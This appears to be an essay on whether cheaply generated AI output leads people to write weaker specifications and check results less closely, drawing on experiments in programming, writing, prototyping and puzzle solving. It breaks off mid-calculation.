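# Whether cheap AI generation weakens the specifications and evaluations that human oversight depends on

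## What the question asks and why oversight depends on specification

Generative AI systems turn a short written request into a draft, an image or a working program, and producing another one costs almost nothing. A person still has to specify what the result should be and decide whether to accept it. Human control over AI depends on both tasks, in everyday use and in training. Cheap generation may weaken that control if people who can always get another attempt say less about what they want and check the results less closely.

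Take a manager at an insurance firm who needs a script that deletes old customer records, because the firm's data-retention policy limits how long it may keep them. She could spend half an hour with the policy and write down what the script must do:

- delete a customer's record seven years after the account closed
- keep any record under a "legal hold", meaning that a lawsuit or investigation obliges the firm to preserve it
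- delete the copies in the reporting database too
- log every deletion, without customers' names
- start with a dry run that lists what the script would delete
- stop and ask if the list covers more than one percent of all records

Or she could type "write a script that deletes customer records older than seven years", ask for ten versions and pick one. Suppose six of them count the seven years from the day the account opened, four count from the last payment, and none checks for legal holds. Comparing the versions may alert her to the date problem, since they disagree about it, but not to the missing check for legal holds, since all ten omit it.

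The manager is the principal, the person on whose behalf an AI system works and who must judge the result. Her six requirements are a specification, a statement of what the result must do or be. A specification can take any form, such as a prompt, a requirements list, a set of tests or a grading rubric. It is an upfront specification if she writes it before seeing any version. Each version is a candidate, an output offered for acceptance, rejection or comparison. Generate-then-select means producing several candidates and choosing among them. The forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously* describes this feature in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where the user sets one task, gets several solutions and picks one. After trying it, the software developer Reece (2025) said that nobody would ask a human assistant to code the same thing twice and then choose.

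Generation cost is the time, money and effort the principal spends to get one more candidate, not counting the effort of judging it. In October 2025 Anthropic charged $5 per million output tokens (short pieces of text) for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, so a 2,000-token script cost one cent and ten versions cost ten cents. Evaluation cost is the time and effort needed to judge one candidate, and it has not fallen as generation cost has. If checking one script carefully takes 20 minutes, checking ten takes three hours and twenty minutes. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) uses the term "oversight burden" for a somewhat larger quantity, which also includes repairing AI output and fitting it into a finished product.

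Oversight is the principal's ability to notice and correct an AI system's work when it departs from what she wanted. For high-risk uses such as medicine, where the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it more fully in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. Monitoring, in their account, means observing outputs against benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms, and a person can intervene only if she understands enough to recognise that she should. AI safety researchers use "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Research on this problem has concentrated on making more effective use of limited human judgment in training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate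 Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight itself to large volumes of AI output.

### The two jobs of a specification

A specification instructs the system and gives the person judging its output a standard that does not come from that output. The second function is easy to overlook because the same sentence often serves both.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reasonable program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, and another drops both 2s and returns 1, 3, 4. Both run and look right, and reading the code more carefully will not settle which one the user meant. That requires information from outside the code, and a single worked example written in advance is enough.

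Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, applies the same reasoning to the now common practice of having one AI system review code written by another. Without an executable specification, Zietsman argues, the review compares the code "against itself, not against intent". A human judge is better placed because she can draw on requirements she already knows and may recognise a breach. But the manager has to remember legal holds while looking at a clean, running script, and nothing in it will remind her.

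A gap in a specification can leave the user without a standard for checking the work, even when the model didn't need the missing instruction. If a model adds a legal-hold check unprompted, the manager has lost nothing by leaving it out of her instructions. But she has no written requirement to check against, so she may well not notice if the next version drops the check. Better models can take over more of the instructing by filling gaps as the user would have, but they cannot take over the standard as easily because, as Lahiri points out, only the user can confirm that a specification is correct.

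The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes the engineering stages of specification (defining the behaviour one wants), validation (making sure that this definition serves the people concerned) and verification (checking that the system meets the definition). A principal who skips specification has nothing to verify the system against and can rely only on a general impression of whether the output seems good.

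### Where AI oversight relies on it

Prompts are the most common specifications and the loosest. Developers publish long documents that set out how their models should behave, but for most tasks the prompt is the only specification. Its usual defect is underspecification, which means it leaves out requirements that the principal has and would apply if asked. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *What Prompts Don't Say* that this matters more for a prompt inside a product, which has to work in situations its author never sees, than for a one-off request, which needs only one satisfactory answer. The retention script is closer to the product prompt, because the manager picks it once and it may run every night for years.

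Acceptance tests are a stricter kind of specification. Each test states an input and the output the program must give, so a machine can run it against any number of candidate programs. Tests are therefore the only kind of specification for which evaluation gets easier as generation does, provided someone has written the right tests.

Many tasks have no single correct answer that a test could check, so developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge, usually another model, uses to grade a response. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verdicts on the separate criteria must then be combined into one number. That number is the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that pushes a model towards whatever scores well. Some rubrics are themselves written by a model. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language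 model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. The standard still comes from outside the responses being graded, because the reference answer existed first. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a more demanding procedure. Subject experts grade a sample, and the developers distil those grades into named and weighted criteria. They train on the rubric only once it ranks examples in the order the experts preferred. When a response scores badly, anyone can trace the score to a particular criterion and ask whether that criterion is wrong.

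Preference labels come closest to the manager's second method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses and mark the better one, often guided only by a word such as "helpful". A "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score well with the reward model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no settled preference to report and form one on the spot, especially on questions of value. They accept that the labels probably do reflect stable preferences where one response is plainly better. If they are right about the harder cases, the labels there reflect no prior standard, and the model learns from whatever the annotator happened to notice.

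### Three links

The worry about cheap generation is a chain of three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

1. Cheaper generation reduces the thinking people do before they generate.
2. Cheaper generation makes their evaluation of the results shallower.
3. The two together let more failures through.

A little arithmetic shows how the first link depends on the second. Say the specification takes *s* minutes to write, each candidate takes *g* minutes to get and *e* minutes to check, and the manager keeps going until a candidate passes. If a share *p* of candidates is acceptable when she has written the specification, and a smaller share *q* when she has not, she needs on average 1/*p* or 1/*q* attempts. Writing the specification saves time overall when

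*s* < (*g* + *e*) × (1/*q* − 1/*p*).

In an invented example, a specification takes 30 minutes to write and each script takes 20 minutes to check. Four in five scripts are acceptable with the specification and one in four without it, so the specification saves an average of 2.75 attempts. That saves 385 minutes if a colleague needs two hours for each attempt. If an AI system delivers scripts instantly, it saves only 55 minutes, which is still more than the 30 spent writing the specification. The specification stops saving time overall if the requester spends less than about eleven minutes checking each script. The calculation may understate the value of a specification, because it assumes that the requester catches every failure without a written standard. People don't do this calculation before they type a request, and how they respond to faster generation is an empirical question.

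The simplest mechanism for the second link is that a reviewer's limited time is divided among more outputs. A manager with one free hour can give a single script sixty minutes or ten scripts six minutes each. The problem gets worse when one person generates and another has to check. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a commentary drawing on an industry panel, Tate and Yang describe staff who produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and pass it to an expert, who needs hours to fix it and sometimes leaves it uncorrected. The same firms were also cutting staff and deadlines, so cheap generation only partly explains the problem. It could also have the opposite effect and make a principal harder to please, because rejecting a one-cent script has neither the expense nor the awkwardness of rejecting a colleague's week of work.

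The third link concerns false acceptance, which happens when a principal accepts a candidate that fails one of her requirements. Generate-then-select carries this risk, but it also makes it more likely that at least one candidate is acceptable. If each script independently has a one in four chance of being acceptable, ten scripts include at least one acceptable script 94 percent of the time. This helps only if the judge can tell which script is acceptable. If the manager chooses by tidiness, and tidiness is unrelated to the six requirements, her chance of choosing an acceptable script is still one in four. The 94 percent figure is also too optimistic, because ten drafts from one model tend to share their omissions.

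The third link could fail even if the first two hold. Models might become good enough, and bad candidates rare enough, that a principal could specify less and look less without accepting more failures. Her oversight would still be weaker in the sense defined above, but the harm would be harder to find.

### The rival view

Many people who build things would say that easier generation improves specifications, because nobody can write a good one before seeing some attempts. The manager may never have considered when the seven years start until her ten versions differed on it. On this view, candidates help principals discover questions they need to answer, and easier generation helps them discover more.

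Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that problems of social policy "cannot be definitively described". Many requests to AI systems are harder to define than a deletion script but easier than urban poverty. The Singapore AI Safety Institute considers it an unsolved problem to define a user's goals when her preferences are "malleable, constructed, or incomplete". A long upfront specification from such a user would be precise about the wrong things. People's standards also change as they look at outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. The new standards may be better, or people may be settling for what they were given, as when the manager sees six scripts count from the opening date and decides to accept it.

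Berry and Wing (1984) offered a way to reconcile the two positions. They observed that specifying first and prototyping first had both produced good software, and proposed that both worked because the final implementation was the second time through careful thinking about the problem. If so, whether developers make a second pass matters more than whether they start by specifying or prototyping. Easily generated candidates help a principal who treats the first batch as a draft of her requirements, but they do harm when that batch looks finished and she accepts a candidate from it.

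### What a decisive test would look like

To decide between these views, an experimenter has to vary only the cost of generation. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't would not isolate cost, because AI also changes how polished the candidates are and what kinds of mistakes they contain. An experiment could instead give everyone the retention task, the same model and the same amount of time, then randomly assign some participants to get further candidates free and others to pay for each one out of their fee. Charging participants is better than making them wait, because a delay gives them time to think whether or not the cost gives them a reason to. The experimenter also needs to know what participants should want in order to count what they leave out. A policy document with the six requirements scattered through it would provide that standard.

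The first measurement is the quality of the specification, taken before the first candidate appears and again at the end, because the rival view predicts that it improves in between. For a specification in prose, one can count how many of the six requirements it states. For one that a machine can run, Lahiri proposes measuring soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. To test soundness, one checks that the specification accepts every pair in a set of inputs and their correct outputs. To test completeness, one replaces the correct outputs with wrong ones and measures the share it rejects. For example, the log entry for a deletion should omit the customer's name. A specification that only requires a log entry for every deletion accepts entries with or without the name, so it is sound on this case but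 incomplete. Leaving out legal holds is worse. If an account closed eight years ago and is under a hold, a specification with the seven-year rule and no exception for holds rejects the correct output, "keep", and accepts the wrong one, "delete", so it is neither sound nor complete.

The second measurement is evaluation depth, which covers the minutes a person spends, the parts of the code they open and the tests they run. It should be recorded in total as well as per script, since a person who rejects nine scripts at a glance and spends an hour on the tenth has still evaluated in depth. The third measurement is false acceptance, or how often people accept faulty scripts. Everyone should finish by judging the same set of scripts with planted faults, because people who wrote better specifications will have received better scripts, with fewer faults to miss.

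The experimenter could also give half of each group the complete list of six requirements before the judging, to separate the effect of weak specifications from that of less careful checking. If the people with free candidates accept more faulty scripts only when they lack the list, weak specifications are the cause. If they accept more even with the list, they are checking less closely. If they finish with fuller specifications than the people who paid, and accept fewer faulty scripts, the rival view is right.

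## Early forms of the worry: interactive computers, word processors and prototypes, 1968 to 1989

Long before generative AI, critics worried that people would think less before each attempt if a tool made it easier to try again. In the 1960s the worry was about programmers who could run a program whenever they liked. By the 1980s it was about writers with word processors, and about developers who built a trial version of a system before writing down what it should do. Researchers tested the idea in all three settings, mostly with small groups, but only the work on word processors measured planning directly.

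### Batch computing and time-sharing

In batch computing, a programmer handed a program to the computer centre's staff and came back hours later for the result. One typing mistake could make the whole wait useless. Time-sharing let many people work at terminals connected to a single computer, which switched between them so quickly that each person seemed to have it to themselves. A programmer could now run a program, watch it fail, change a line and immediately run it again.

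Time-sharing needed more expensive equipment, so managers wanted to know whether it was worth the money. Its advocates said it saved programmers' time. Many critics believed that programmers would "grow lazy" and pick up careless habits, according to Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968). Their paper, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, reports two of the first controlled experiments on the question.

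In the main experiment, twelve experienced programmers each wrote two programs. "Algebra" had to read equations typed at a terminal and work out their values, and "Maze" had to find the only path through a grid of 400 cells. Half the programmers debugged Algebra online, with immediate responses, and Maze offline. The other half did the reverse. To simulate batch computing, the experimenters made offline programmers submit a written request for each run and wait two hours for the result. Most of the programmers complained, although most real computer centres took considerably longer.

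Debugging Algebra took an average of 34.5 hours online and 50.2 offline, and debugging Maze took 4.0 and 12.3. The offline hours include waiting, which could explain the whole gap, since eight two-hour waits account for about the whole difference on Algebra and four for that on Maze. Sackman and colleagues suggested that the online advantage might disappear as the wait approached zero. But in their second experiment, in which nine trainees worked on two easier problems, the interactive condition saved more time than the waiting accounted for, even though trainees in the non-interactive condition usually waited only minutes for a terminal. With so few trainees, chance could easily have produced that difference.

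The statistical evidence from the main experiment was also weak. The slowest programmer needed 170 hours to debug Algebra and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. With so much variation among twelve people, the online advantage in raw hours was not statistically significant. It was significant at the 10 percent level when the researchers analysed the square roots of the hours, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and at the 2.5 percent level when they also adjusted for how long each person had taken to write the code. *Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry's survey of experiments on software requirements, treats the result as a failure to find an effect, because individual differences masked it. Butler Lampson, in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* (1967), had already complained that an earlier report on the experiment did not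 consider what its numbers meant.

The 28 to 1 ratio became famous as a measure of how much programmers differ in ability, but Dickey called this a misinterpretation in *Programmer Variability*. The range mixes people who debugged online with people who waited two hours for each run, so it doesn't measure ability alone.

Even a better analysis would not have settled whether programmers grew lazy. All twelve wrote their code offline, and the two conditions began only when they started debugging, so any thinking they did before the first run took place in the same setting. The experimenters also supplied the problem statement and a fixed set of test inputs, and they counted a program as finished once it handled those inputs without errors. A programmer therefore had no chance to write a weak specification or to accept a faulty program too soon. Dickey cites a related objection from the computer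 scientist Gerald Weinberg, that the experiment ignored a program's quality beyond whether it passed the tests.

The experienced programmers used about 30 percent less computer time offline than online, which hints at a change in working habits. Sackman and colleagues proposed that people working online deliberately used extra machine time for trial and error to save themselves effort. The insurance manager does the same when she asks for ten scripts instead of reading the retention policy. But the difference in the experienced programmers' computer time was not statistically significant, and the trainees used less computer time online than offline. The researchers also offered a competing explanation, that uninterrupted work spares a programmer from recalling the whole problem after every wait.

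### Pen and word processor

Word processors made it easier to change a text. A writer with a pen who discovers on page three that the argument is in the wrong order has to copy out pages one and two again, so she has good reason to settle the order first. On a computer she can move the paragraphs in seconds. By 1988 critics had published complaints about the results. Gerald Grow (1988), in *How Computers Cause Bad Writing*, drew on seven years of editing the computer-written prose of engineers, biologists, Army officers and other professionals, few of whom had formally studied writing since their first year of college.

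Christina Haas (1989), in *How the Writing Medium Shapes the Writing Process*, compared how writers planned when using pen and paper, a word processor alone, or both together. She had them think aloud as they worked so that she could identify when they were planning. She distinguished planning before any text was written from planning during the writing, and conceptual planning, about what to say and why, from lower-level decisions such as which sentence should come next.

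Writers using only the word processor planned significantly less before they began. They also planned significantly less in total, so planning while writing did not make up the difference. Conceptual planning fell significantly too. Of the early experiments, this one came closest to testing the first step in the argument, that people think less beforehand when each attempt takes less effort, and the result supports it.

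Haas's comparison, however, changed more than the ease of revising, because writers at a computer also type instead of writing by hand and read their text on a screen. Her later work suggests that the medium matters. In an experiment described in a review of her book *Writing Technology*, seven of nine writers forgot more of their essays' points after using a word processor than after using pen and paper. Haas concluded that the medium can affect writers' sense of what their own text means and how it is organised. She suggested that reduced planning might partly explain the forgetting. If she is right, people who plan less may also be less able to check the result, because they remember less of what they were trying to say.

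The evidence that less planning produces worse writing is weaker. *Writers' Planning Strategies* summarises work by Carey, Flower and colleagues (1987), who found that adults who planned more and better while thinking aloud wrote better texts. But good writers may simply plan more, in which case making a poor writer plan would not necessarily help. *Writing as process and product* reports two later experiments, one with 84 undergraduates who had little experience of word processing and the other with 64 who otherwise always wrote by computer. The students wrote letters by hand or on a computer, and the handwritten letters got higher ratings for quality. The experiments measured the letters and the revisions but not the planning, so they cannot show that planning made the difference.

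### Specification and prototype

Software developers had a version of this argument about prototypes, which are early working versions of a system, built so that people can try it. In the early 1980s, new tools that automatically produced routine code made prototypes much cheaper. The trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1981) described a company where a purchasing manager designed his own reports on screen after about an hour's instruction and revised them until he was satisfied.

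In 1987, a US Defense Science Board task force worried that standard procedures were discouraging prototypes by requiring complete specifications first, as Barry Boehm recounts in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (1988). Kwan and Berry, however, reproduce figures from 25 NASA projects in which those that spent a larger share of their budget on preliminary study tended to overrun by less. At the extremes, a project that spent 4 percent on study overran by 165 percent, and one that spent 23 percent overran by 20 percent. Kwan and Berry point out that longer study may have prevented expensive mistakes or may just have produced more realistic budgets.

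Boehm had already compared the two approaches in *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984). Seven teams of graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, each had ten weeks to build an interactive program for estimating the cost of software projects. The formulas came from a published model, but each team had to design its own screens, commands and file storage. Four teams had to submit a requirements specification in week three and a design specification in week six. The other three wrote neither and had to demonstrate a prototype in week five. All seven delivered a working program with manuals.

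Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) give the averages in *Prototyping and Specifying*. Boehm and his co-authors assigned the quality scores, which run from 0 to 10, after using each program.

| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program size (lines of code) | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Effort per team (hours) | 584 | 325 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 |
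| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 |

The prototyping teams wrote about 40 percent less code than the specifying teams, spent about 45 percent less time, and produced programs that were easier to use and learn. The specifying teams' programs did more and were better protected against crashes and lost data. Their designs were also more coherent, which made the separately written parts easier to combine. The four quality scores add up to almost the same total for both approaches, 18.17 and 18.23.

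Both sides can cite these results. Advocates of building first can say that the prototyping teams produced equally good software in little more than half the time. Advocates of specifying first can answer that those teams saved the time by leaving things out, and that a program which loses its users' data is not equally good. Each approach may have scored well where it did because trying a prototype exposes some faults more readily than others. A user notices a confusing menu within minutes but may never discover that a badly timed crash destroys her files, because nothing on the screen shows it.

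Specifications also had drawbacks. Kwan and Berry recount that when a new feature came up, the specifying teams tended to add it because it was "just another sentence in the spec". The prototyping teams, who had a better idea of the work involved, said they would add it only if they had time. The students judged the specified programs to be better designed and more robust, but most said they would rather maintain the prototyped ones.

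Seven teams are too few for firm conclusions, and the two groups differed in other ways. The prototyping teams had more programming experience, averaging 53 months against 36. They were also smaller, with seven members in all against eleven, so the saving per person was only about a third, at 139 hours instead of 212. Some of that saving came from not having to write two documents. The task also suited prototyping, because most of the code in every version was user interface. Above all, the experiment did not vary how much work an attempt took. The students built their prototypes by hand, and the experiment varied whether they had to write a specification or build something first.

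Seewaldt later helped to repeat the exercise with a mixture of the two approaches. In 1990 five students at Aalborg University in Denmark, in two teams, built the same product using Boehm's spiral model. In each cycle of this method, developers identify the biggest uncertainty and then write a specification or build a prototype to resolve it. The students' programs averaged 7.17 for functionality, 7.84 for robustness, 7.00 for ease of use and 6.00 for ease of learning. Mathiassen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with the earlier ones, since the Danish students had better tools and fewer other courses, and had helped design the experiment. Still, the mixed approach showed no sign of the weak robustness seen with prototyping alone.

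### Lost planning and postponed planning

Haas's writers and Boehm's prototyping teams both did less planning on paper before they started, but they may have either postponed the rest or lost it. Planning is postponed if people do it later, while they work or after they have seen a first version, and lost if they never do it. Suppose a writer with a pen makes ten planning decisions before starting and twenty along the way. If on a computer she makes four before starting and twenty-six along the way, she has postponed six. If she makes four and twenty, she has lost six. A researcher who counts only the decisions made before the first sentence will get four in both cases.

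Haas counted both, and the total fell, so her writers planned less overall. Boehm's experiment gives only indirect evidence. The prototyping teams seem to have postponed decisions about how the program should look and respond until they had something to try, and the ease-of-use scores suggest that waiting improved those decisions. The low robustness scores suggest that the teams never made some decisions about errors and crashes. Sackman and colleagues' experiment gives no evidence about either possibility, because their programmers had written the code before the conditions diverged.

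Postponed planning can work very well. Kwan and Berry describe a drawing program that Berry commissioned from a student, Lihua Ou, with the user's manual as its specification. Ou had allowed two months for requirements, but Berry kept sending the manual back, and it took nearly five months and eleven versions. The project still finished in the planned ten months because coding and testing went much faster than expected. Berry could be so exacting because he had used prototypes by earlier students and knew what he wanted. The case involves only one developer and one customer, but it fits Berry and Wing's suggestion that a second careful pass through the problem is what matters.

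The timing of planning matters for oversight even when people plan as much as before. A requirement written after the first candidate appears may be better informed, as Berry's were, but it may also describe what the principal has just been shown. If she puts off planning until after she has accepted a result, it is too late to prevent a false acceptance. For example, if the insurance manager thinks of legal holds only after the script has run for a month, the records are already gone.

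## Puzzle experiments on the cost of a move and the amount of planning, 1991 to 2013

Haas's experiment could not separate the ease of revising from the other effects of writing on a computer. Computer puzzles allow a cleaner comparison because an experimenter can give everyone the same problem on the same screen and change only the effort each move takes, sometimes by no more than two or three seconds. These experiments provide the best causal evidence that people plan less when acting takes less effort. In some of them, though, people planned later rather than less, and in others extra planning made little difference to the result.

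### The cost of a move

The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three frame holding eight numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides neighbouring tiles into the space, one at a time, until the tiles match a goal arrangement. Each move is simple, but the player often has to push a correctly placed tile out of the way to let another through. *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead* (Chambers, 2006), a doctoral thesis from Cardiff University, describes the typical beginner as "hill-climbing", which means choosing whichever move makes the board look more like the goal.

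In 1998 Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne published four experiments on whether such habits depend on how much effort a move takes. They expected this because thinking ahead also takes effort, so a player who can move a tile easily has little reason to think first. With the 8-puzzle, they let some participants move a tile by pressing a function key and made others type a string of characters.

The people who had to type solved the puzzle in significantly fewer moves, paused longer between moves, and voiced more plans when thinking aloud. Chambers reports that by their sixth attempt they were close to the shortest possible solution of 17 moves, and that by the end of testing they also needed less time. They kept their advantage after switching to the version with easy moves, so they had apparently learned a different way of solving the puzzle.

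Another of the four experiments revisited a 1991 result by Svendsen, who found that people mastered a five-disk Tower of Hanoi in fewer attempts if they typed commands than if they used a mouse. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Svendsen suggested that the two interfaces led to different modes of learning. O'Hara and Payne gave everyone a keyboard and varied only the cost of each move. The group with costlier moves again needed fewer of them, which suggests that cost explains at least part of Svendsen's result.

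O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, then varied the cost of a move in other ways. In the slide-jump puzzle, where two sets of pieces have to change places along a row, they raised only the cost of undoing a move. In the 8-puzzle they used a lockout, a period after each move when the computer accepts no input. According to Chambers, the lockout lasted 3.3 seconds for one group and 7 seconds for the other. They also tried a lockout in a task similar to office administration, the closest of these experiments to ordinary work. In every experiment, a higher cost led to more planning and shorter solutions.

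A lockout is an imperfect test because people may think during a seven-second wait only because they have nothing else to do. The undo experiment largely avoids this problem, since participants could move forward as fast as they liked and their only reason to think was to avoid going back. Lockouts can also be too long. In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971), twenty people solved a planning problem on an early interactive system. Those who had to wait five minutes after each set of results did better work in less time than those with free access, but an eight-minute wait was disruptive, especially for experienced users.

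Chambers also questions whether people who face costly moves look any further ahead. They may just choose the next move more carefully. Looking ahead and choosing carefully would both shorten a solution, but they would affect a specification differently. Care over the next step might produce a better-worded request without bringing to mind any requirement the writer had overlooked.

### The cost of looking at the goal

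Other experiments changed the effort of solving a puzzle by making the goal harder to see, while leaving the moves alone. The theory behind these experiments came from a simpler task, in which people copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks. Grey boxes covered the pattern until the participant moved the mouse over it. People looked at the pattern an average of 6.4 times per trial when it appeared at once, and 4.1 times when they had to wait an extra second. With the extra wait, their first look lasted 2.3 seconds instead of 1.2, and they then placed 2.9 blocks correctly instead of 1.9.

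Gray, Sims and colleagues ran that experiment in 2006 and explained the result in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* by distinguishing two effects of an interface. Hard constraints determine what a person can do, while soft constraints make some ways of doing it quicker than others. On this account, people tend to drift towards the quickest way, so they look again when looking is quick and memorise when it is slow. The hypothesis covers routines lasting from about a third of a second to three seconds, and Gray and colleagues accept that training or a deliberate decision can override the tendency.

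Choosing the quickest next step can produce a worse result overall. Gray and Fu (2004) had people program a simulated video recorder. One group could see the details of the show throughout, just below the recorder, a second had to click on a grey box to see each detail, and a third had to memorise the details before starting. The third group made fewer errors and learned the task in fewer trials than either of the others. People who could have checked the details at any moment often relied on half-learned memories instead. The insurance manager might likewise rely on a half-learned memory of the retention policy, even with it open in another window.

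*Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind* (Waldron, Patrick and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment that varied both the effort of making a move and the effort of seeing the goal. Seventy-two students slid ten coloured blocks around a four-by-four grid to match a target pattern. Some moved a block with an arrow key, while others had to type a command such as "move_left", which took about 2.5 seconds longer. The experiment separately varied access to the target, which was always visible, appeared when the student moved the mouse over it, or appeared only after a further 2.5 seconds.

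Typing reduced the average number of moves per problem from 44.6 to 35.8. It also reduced errors from 0.16 to 0.09 per problem. An error meant pressing the stop button when the two patterns did not match, which is the closest these experiments come to a false acceptance. Making the target harder to see increased both measures, from 38.0 moves and 0.06 errors per problem in the easiest condition to 42.4 moves and 0.19 errors in the hardest.

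Friction, meaning effort or delay that a designer adds to make people think, can therefore help or harm depending on where it is added. If the result carries over to AI systems, a designer who wants better oversight might make it slower to request another candidate, but should keep the requirements as easy to consult as possible.

### Planning earlier or planning more

Waldron, Patrick and Duggan (2011), in *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving*, looked more closely at when people plan. They used the same three levels of access to the goal but kept the student's own blocks visible throughout, so students could compare the two patterns whenever they uncovered the goal. In Experiment 1, 36 students each solved twelve problems on the four-by-four grid. Those who had to wait 2.5 seconds to see the goal thought longer before their first move and made more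 moves after each look.

In Experiment 2, the researchers asked another 36 students to think aloud during a harder task, similar to the 8-puzzle, and analysed what 18 of them said. One student who could always see the goal planned once before moving and six times while moving. Another, who had to wait to see the goal, planned six times before moving and never while moving. The group averages differed in the same direction.

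Neither experiment found a difference in the number of moves people needed. In the terms used for Haas's writers, the students with easy access postponed their planning, but they did not need more moves as a result. In the 2006 experiment, harder access had led to longer solutions, perhaps because the students could not see both patterns at once and had to plan from memory.

In *Paying the price works* (2013), Morgan and Patrick again varied access to the goal, this time using a puzzle whose goal is easier to remember. They gave 36 students a series of four-disk Tower of Hanoi problems, each of which takes at least 15 moves.

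| | Goal always visible | Visible on moving the mouse | Mouse and 2.5-second wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time before first move (seconds, without access time) | 7.7 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| Moves per problem | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| Problems solved in the minimum 15 moves | 13% | 22% | 50% |
| Total time per problem (seconds, with access time) | 53.3 | 55.7 | 49.5 |

The students who had to wait needed the fewest moves, and the differences in total time between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. These students looked at the goal only about one and a half times per problem, so the wait added about three seconds per problem compared with only having to move the mouse. They were the only group whose number of perfect solutions rose during the session. In a second experiment, with 54 students, Morgan and Patrick interrupted some of the problems for ten seconds. After the interruption,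 those who had to wait to see the goal finished in fewer moves than those who could always see it.

Extra planning before acting helped here but not in 2011. Morgan and Patrick suggest that the students in the harder 2011 task had too much to remember, or too little practice to develop a good strategy. The Tower of Hanoi also suits a strategy that breaks the problem into steps, starting with the largest disk that is out of place. In the easier 2011 task, almost any sensible route worked, so there was little to gain from finding a better one.

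Chambers reviews other cases in which planning ahead made little difference. In one experiment with the Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi with disks of equal size, younger people planned an average of 6.0 moves ahead and older people 4.2. The older group still solved most of the later problems in about as many moves as the younger group. Chambers argues that people can see the next move from the pegs and disks as they go along, which makes up for poor planning at the start. Similarly, disagreements among the manager's ten scripts can make up for skipped planning, but not for requirements that all ten omit.

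### Forced planning and adaptation to delays

Chambers tested whether a designer can get more planning by requiring it. Half of 38 students had to enter at least three moves at a time on the 8-puzzle, while the rest entered one. The students who entered at least three needed no fewer moves overall and did worse on their first attempt. By the sixth attempt, they still averaged 76 moves for a puzzle that can be solved in 17. They could enter more than three moves at a time but averaged about three. Similarly, a rule that every request must contain three requirements might lead people to write three of doubtful value.

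Requiring a complete plan has worked better. Chambers describes an experiment by Delaney, Knowles and Ericsson (2004) that used water-jar problems, in which people measure out given amounts by pouring water between jars. Participants told to work out the whole solution before pouring took fewer moves than a comparison group. The problems took between three and seven moves, so participants could keep a complete plan in mind.

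Chambers used similar problems to test the effect of a slow computer. For half of the 40 students, the screen took four seconds to respond each time they pressed the "pour" button. These students could enter several pours before pressing it, while the others could enter only one. The delayed group solved 32 of 100 problems in the fewest possible moves, compared with 14 for the other group. Total time did not differ significantly between the groups.

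The delay nevertheless had less effect on planning than Chambers had hoped. In earlier experiments, a scoreboard that rewarded planning had gradually led people to enter about four moves at a time. With the delay, the number of moves people entered at a time did not grow steadily, and on the last three of the five problems nobody entered a complete solution in one go. Chambers concluded that the delay had less effect because people had adapted to it.

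If users of AI systems adapt in the same way, a short pause before each answer might lose its value. But Chambers inferred the adaptation partly by comparing experiments that also differed in their interface and selection of participants, and this experiment's results don't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of being able to enter several moves. Other results suggest that people don't adapt. The effect of a delayed goal showed no sign of fading with practice in the 2011 experiments, and it grew with practice in Morgan and Patrick's.

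### How much specifying is worthwhile

People may plan less when attempts take little effort because planning less is then sensible. The earlier calculation about the retention script tested whether a specification of fixed length saves time. In practice, the manager also has to decide how long to spend writing the specification. A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates how the best amount of time depends on the effort each attempt takes.

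As before, let *s* be the minutes she spends specifying, *g* the minutes needed to get a candidate and *e* the minutes needed to check one. Suppose each candidate is acceptable with probability

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *a*),

where *a* is the number of minutes of specifying that would make half the candidates acceptable. With no specification every candidate fails, and each further minute of specifying helps less than the one before. On average she needs 1/*p* attempts, which equals 1 + *a*/*s*, so her expected total time is

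*T* = *s* + (*g* + *e*)(1 + *a*/*s*).

A longer specification adds to the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest when one more minute of specifying would save exactly one minute of generating and checking. In calculus terms, the derivative 1 − *a*(*g* + *e*)/*s*² is then zero, which gives

*s*\* = √(*a*(*g* + *e*)).

With *a* set at 10 minutes, the model gives these results:

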